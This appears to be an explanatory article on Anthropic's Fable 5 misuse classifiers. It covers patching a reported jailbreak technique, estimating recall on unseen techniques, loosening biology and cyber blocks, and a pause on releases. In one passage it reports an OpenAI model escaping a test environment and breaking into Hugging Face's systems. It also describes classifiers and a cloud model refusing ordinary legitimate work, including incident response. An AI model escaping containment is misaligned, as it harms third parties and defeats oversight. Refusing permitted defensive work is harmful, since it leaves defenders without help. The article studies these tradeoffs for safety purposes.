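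### What blocking a known technique shows

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

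The 99% figure is recall on one technique that the classifier was built to stop. More test prompts using the same technique would make the figure more precise but reveal little about recall on other techniques. Karne's retrained guards, for example, improved much more on the style of wording they had trained on than on other styles.

A developer could estimate performance on unfamiliar techniques by leaving each known technique out of training in turn. With $K$ techniques, the average would be

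$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{(-k)}$$

where $R_k^{(-k)}$ is the recall on technique $k$ of a classifier trained on all the others. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks that use any of five techniques it has trained on, but only 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% when it has trained on the other four. Its average on left-out techniques is 60%, which is a better guide to its performance on the next new one. Even this could be too optimistic, because the known techniques may resemble each other more than a new one resembles any of them, and attackers choose new ones precisely because they work.

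A patch can still be worthwhile because it stops others from reusing a published method, so an attacker has to spend time finding another. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

### Fewer blocks in biology

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users had seen sessions stop mid-task before the change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks (handovers to an older model, by then Opus 5) fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about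 laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions.

Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve both good and bad ends. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. In an invented example, the old classifier produces 1,000 fallbacks a day, 20 of them for harmful requests. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks, which could include all 20 harmful requests or only 10. If only 10 remain, the new classifier misses half of the harmful requests the old one caught.

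*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, also describes the same change slightly differently. It gives 85% as the reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than a reduction in all biology fallbacks.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Some of that drop came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old classifier had blocked on purpose. The model was still not allowed to write code that exploits them. It also still handed over penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, and some methods of searching for vulnerabilities in finished programs.

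The best published evidence on misses after these changes concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's safeguards itself, commissioned tests from two other organisations and had Gray Swan run automated attacks. It found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. These results don't show how many less severe jailbreaks exist or whether the narrower biology classifier misses more.

### What defenders and biologists lose

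Security staff, who need to handle the same material as attackers, have a particular complaint about classifiers. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes an incident from July 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model, which delayed the response. Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

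How persuasive this is depends on how far Fable 5 is ahead of models without such safeguards. Bianco thinks open models have nearly caught up. If that is right, blocking attackers from Fable 5 prevents little harm, although defenders able to run an open model also lose less. Anthropic thinks the Mythos class gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. If so, the blocks prevent more harm, but defenders also lose more. Figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggest a large difference between Anthropic's models. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla's team found 271 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 22 security-related bugs in earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, though the two searches may have differed in scale.

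Dozens of security experts similarly argued in an open letter during the June withdrawal that losing access to the model would slow the people who repair software. They objected to the government's order, which removed the model entirely, not to the classifiers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *AI #173* that no classifier can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, because a model cannot be good at writing secure code without knowing what makes code insecure. A developer would have to allow requests close to the forbidden ones or give up much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1 is a partial concession. Anthropic moved the boundary to requests for a working exploit, which are easier to recognise than the purpose of a search.

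The blocked subjects include some of the most valuable uses for biologists. One was molecular design, which Fable 5 routed to an older model. Many drugs work by binding to a target, and Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

### The case for caution

Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that was not available elsewhere. Harmless and harmful research can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A capable attacker can present a dangerous task as research of this kind, so a classifier that allows every plausible request will allow some attacks.

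The difference in costs justifies blocking many requests that are probably harmless. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$, blocking it is the better choice when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the product should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Handing blocked requests to a capable older model makes false alarms less bad, which lowers this limit. But the calculation assumes that a block prevents the harm. If the attacker can get the same help from another model, a miss adds less harm and the case for such a low limit is weaker.

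Anthropic also defends the broad launch by arguing that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. The delay would have denied access to people outside biology as well.

Checking who is asking can help when the text alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful. A drug researcher and an attacker may send the same request, but they have different employers and records. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic described programmes that give vetted security staff and life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. At the time of the announcement, only some US organisations had access, so the classifier still assessed most researchers' requests by their wording.

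### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

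This decision is separate from the six-week delay that led most headlines that day. That delay applies to the start of training for the next model, and its main purposes are to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

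Amodei's explanation of the release pause gives no miss rate, so it doesn't show that Fable 5's classifiers had gotten worse. A classifier with an unchanged miss rate can become inadequate when the model behind it improves, because each miss then gives an attacker more help. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again, as it did in June, and released the new models with more false alarms, but it chose to delay them.
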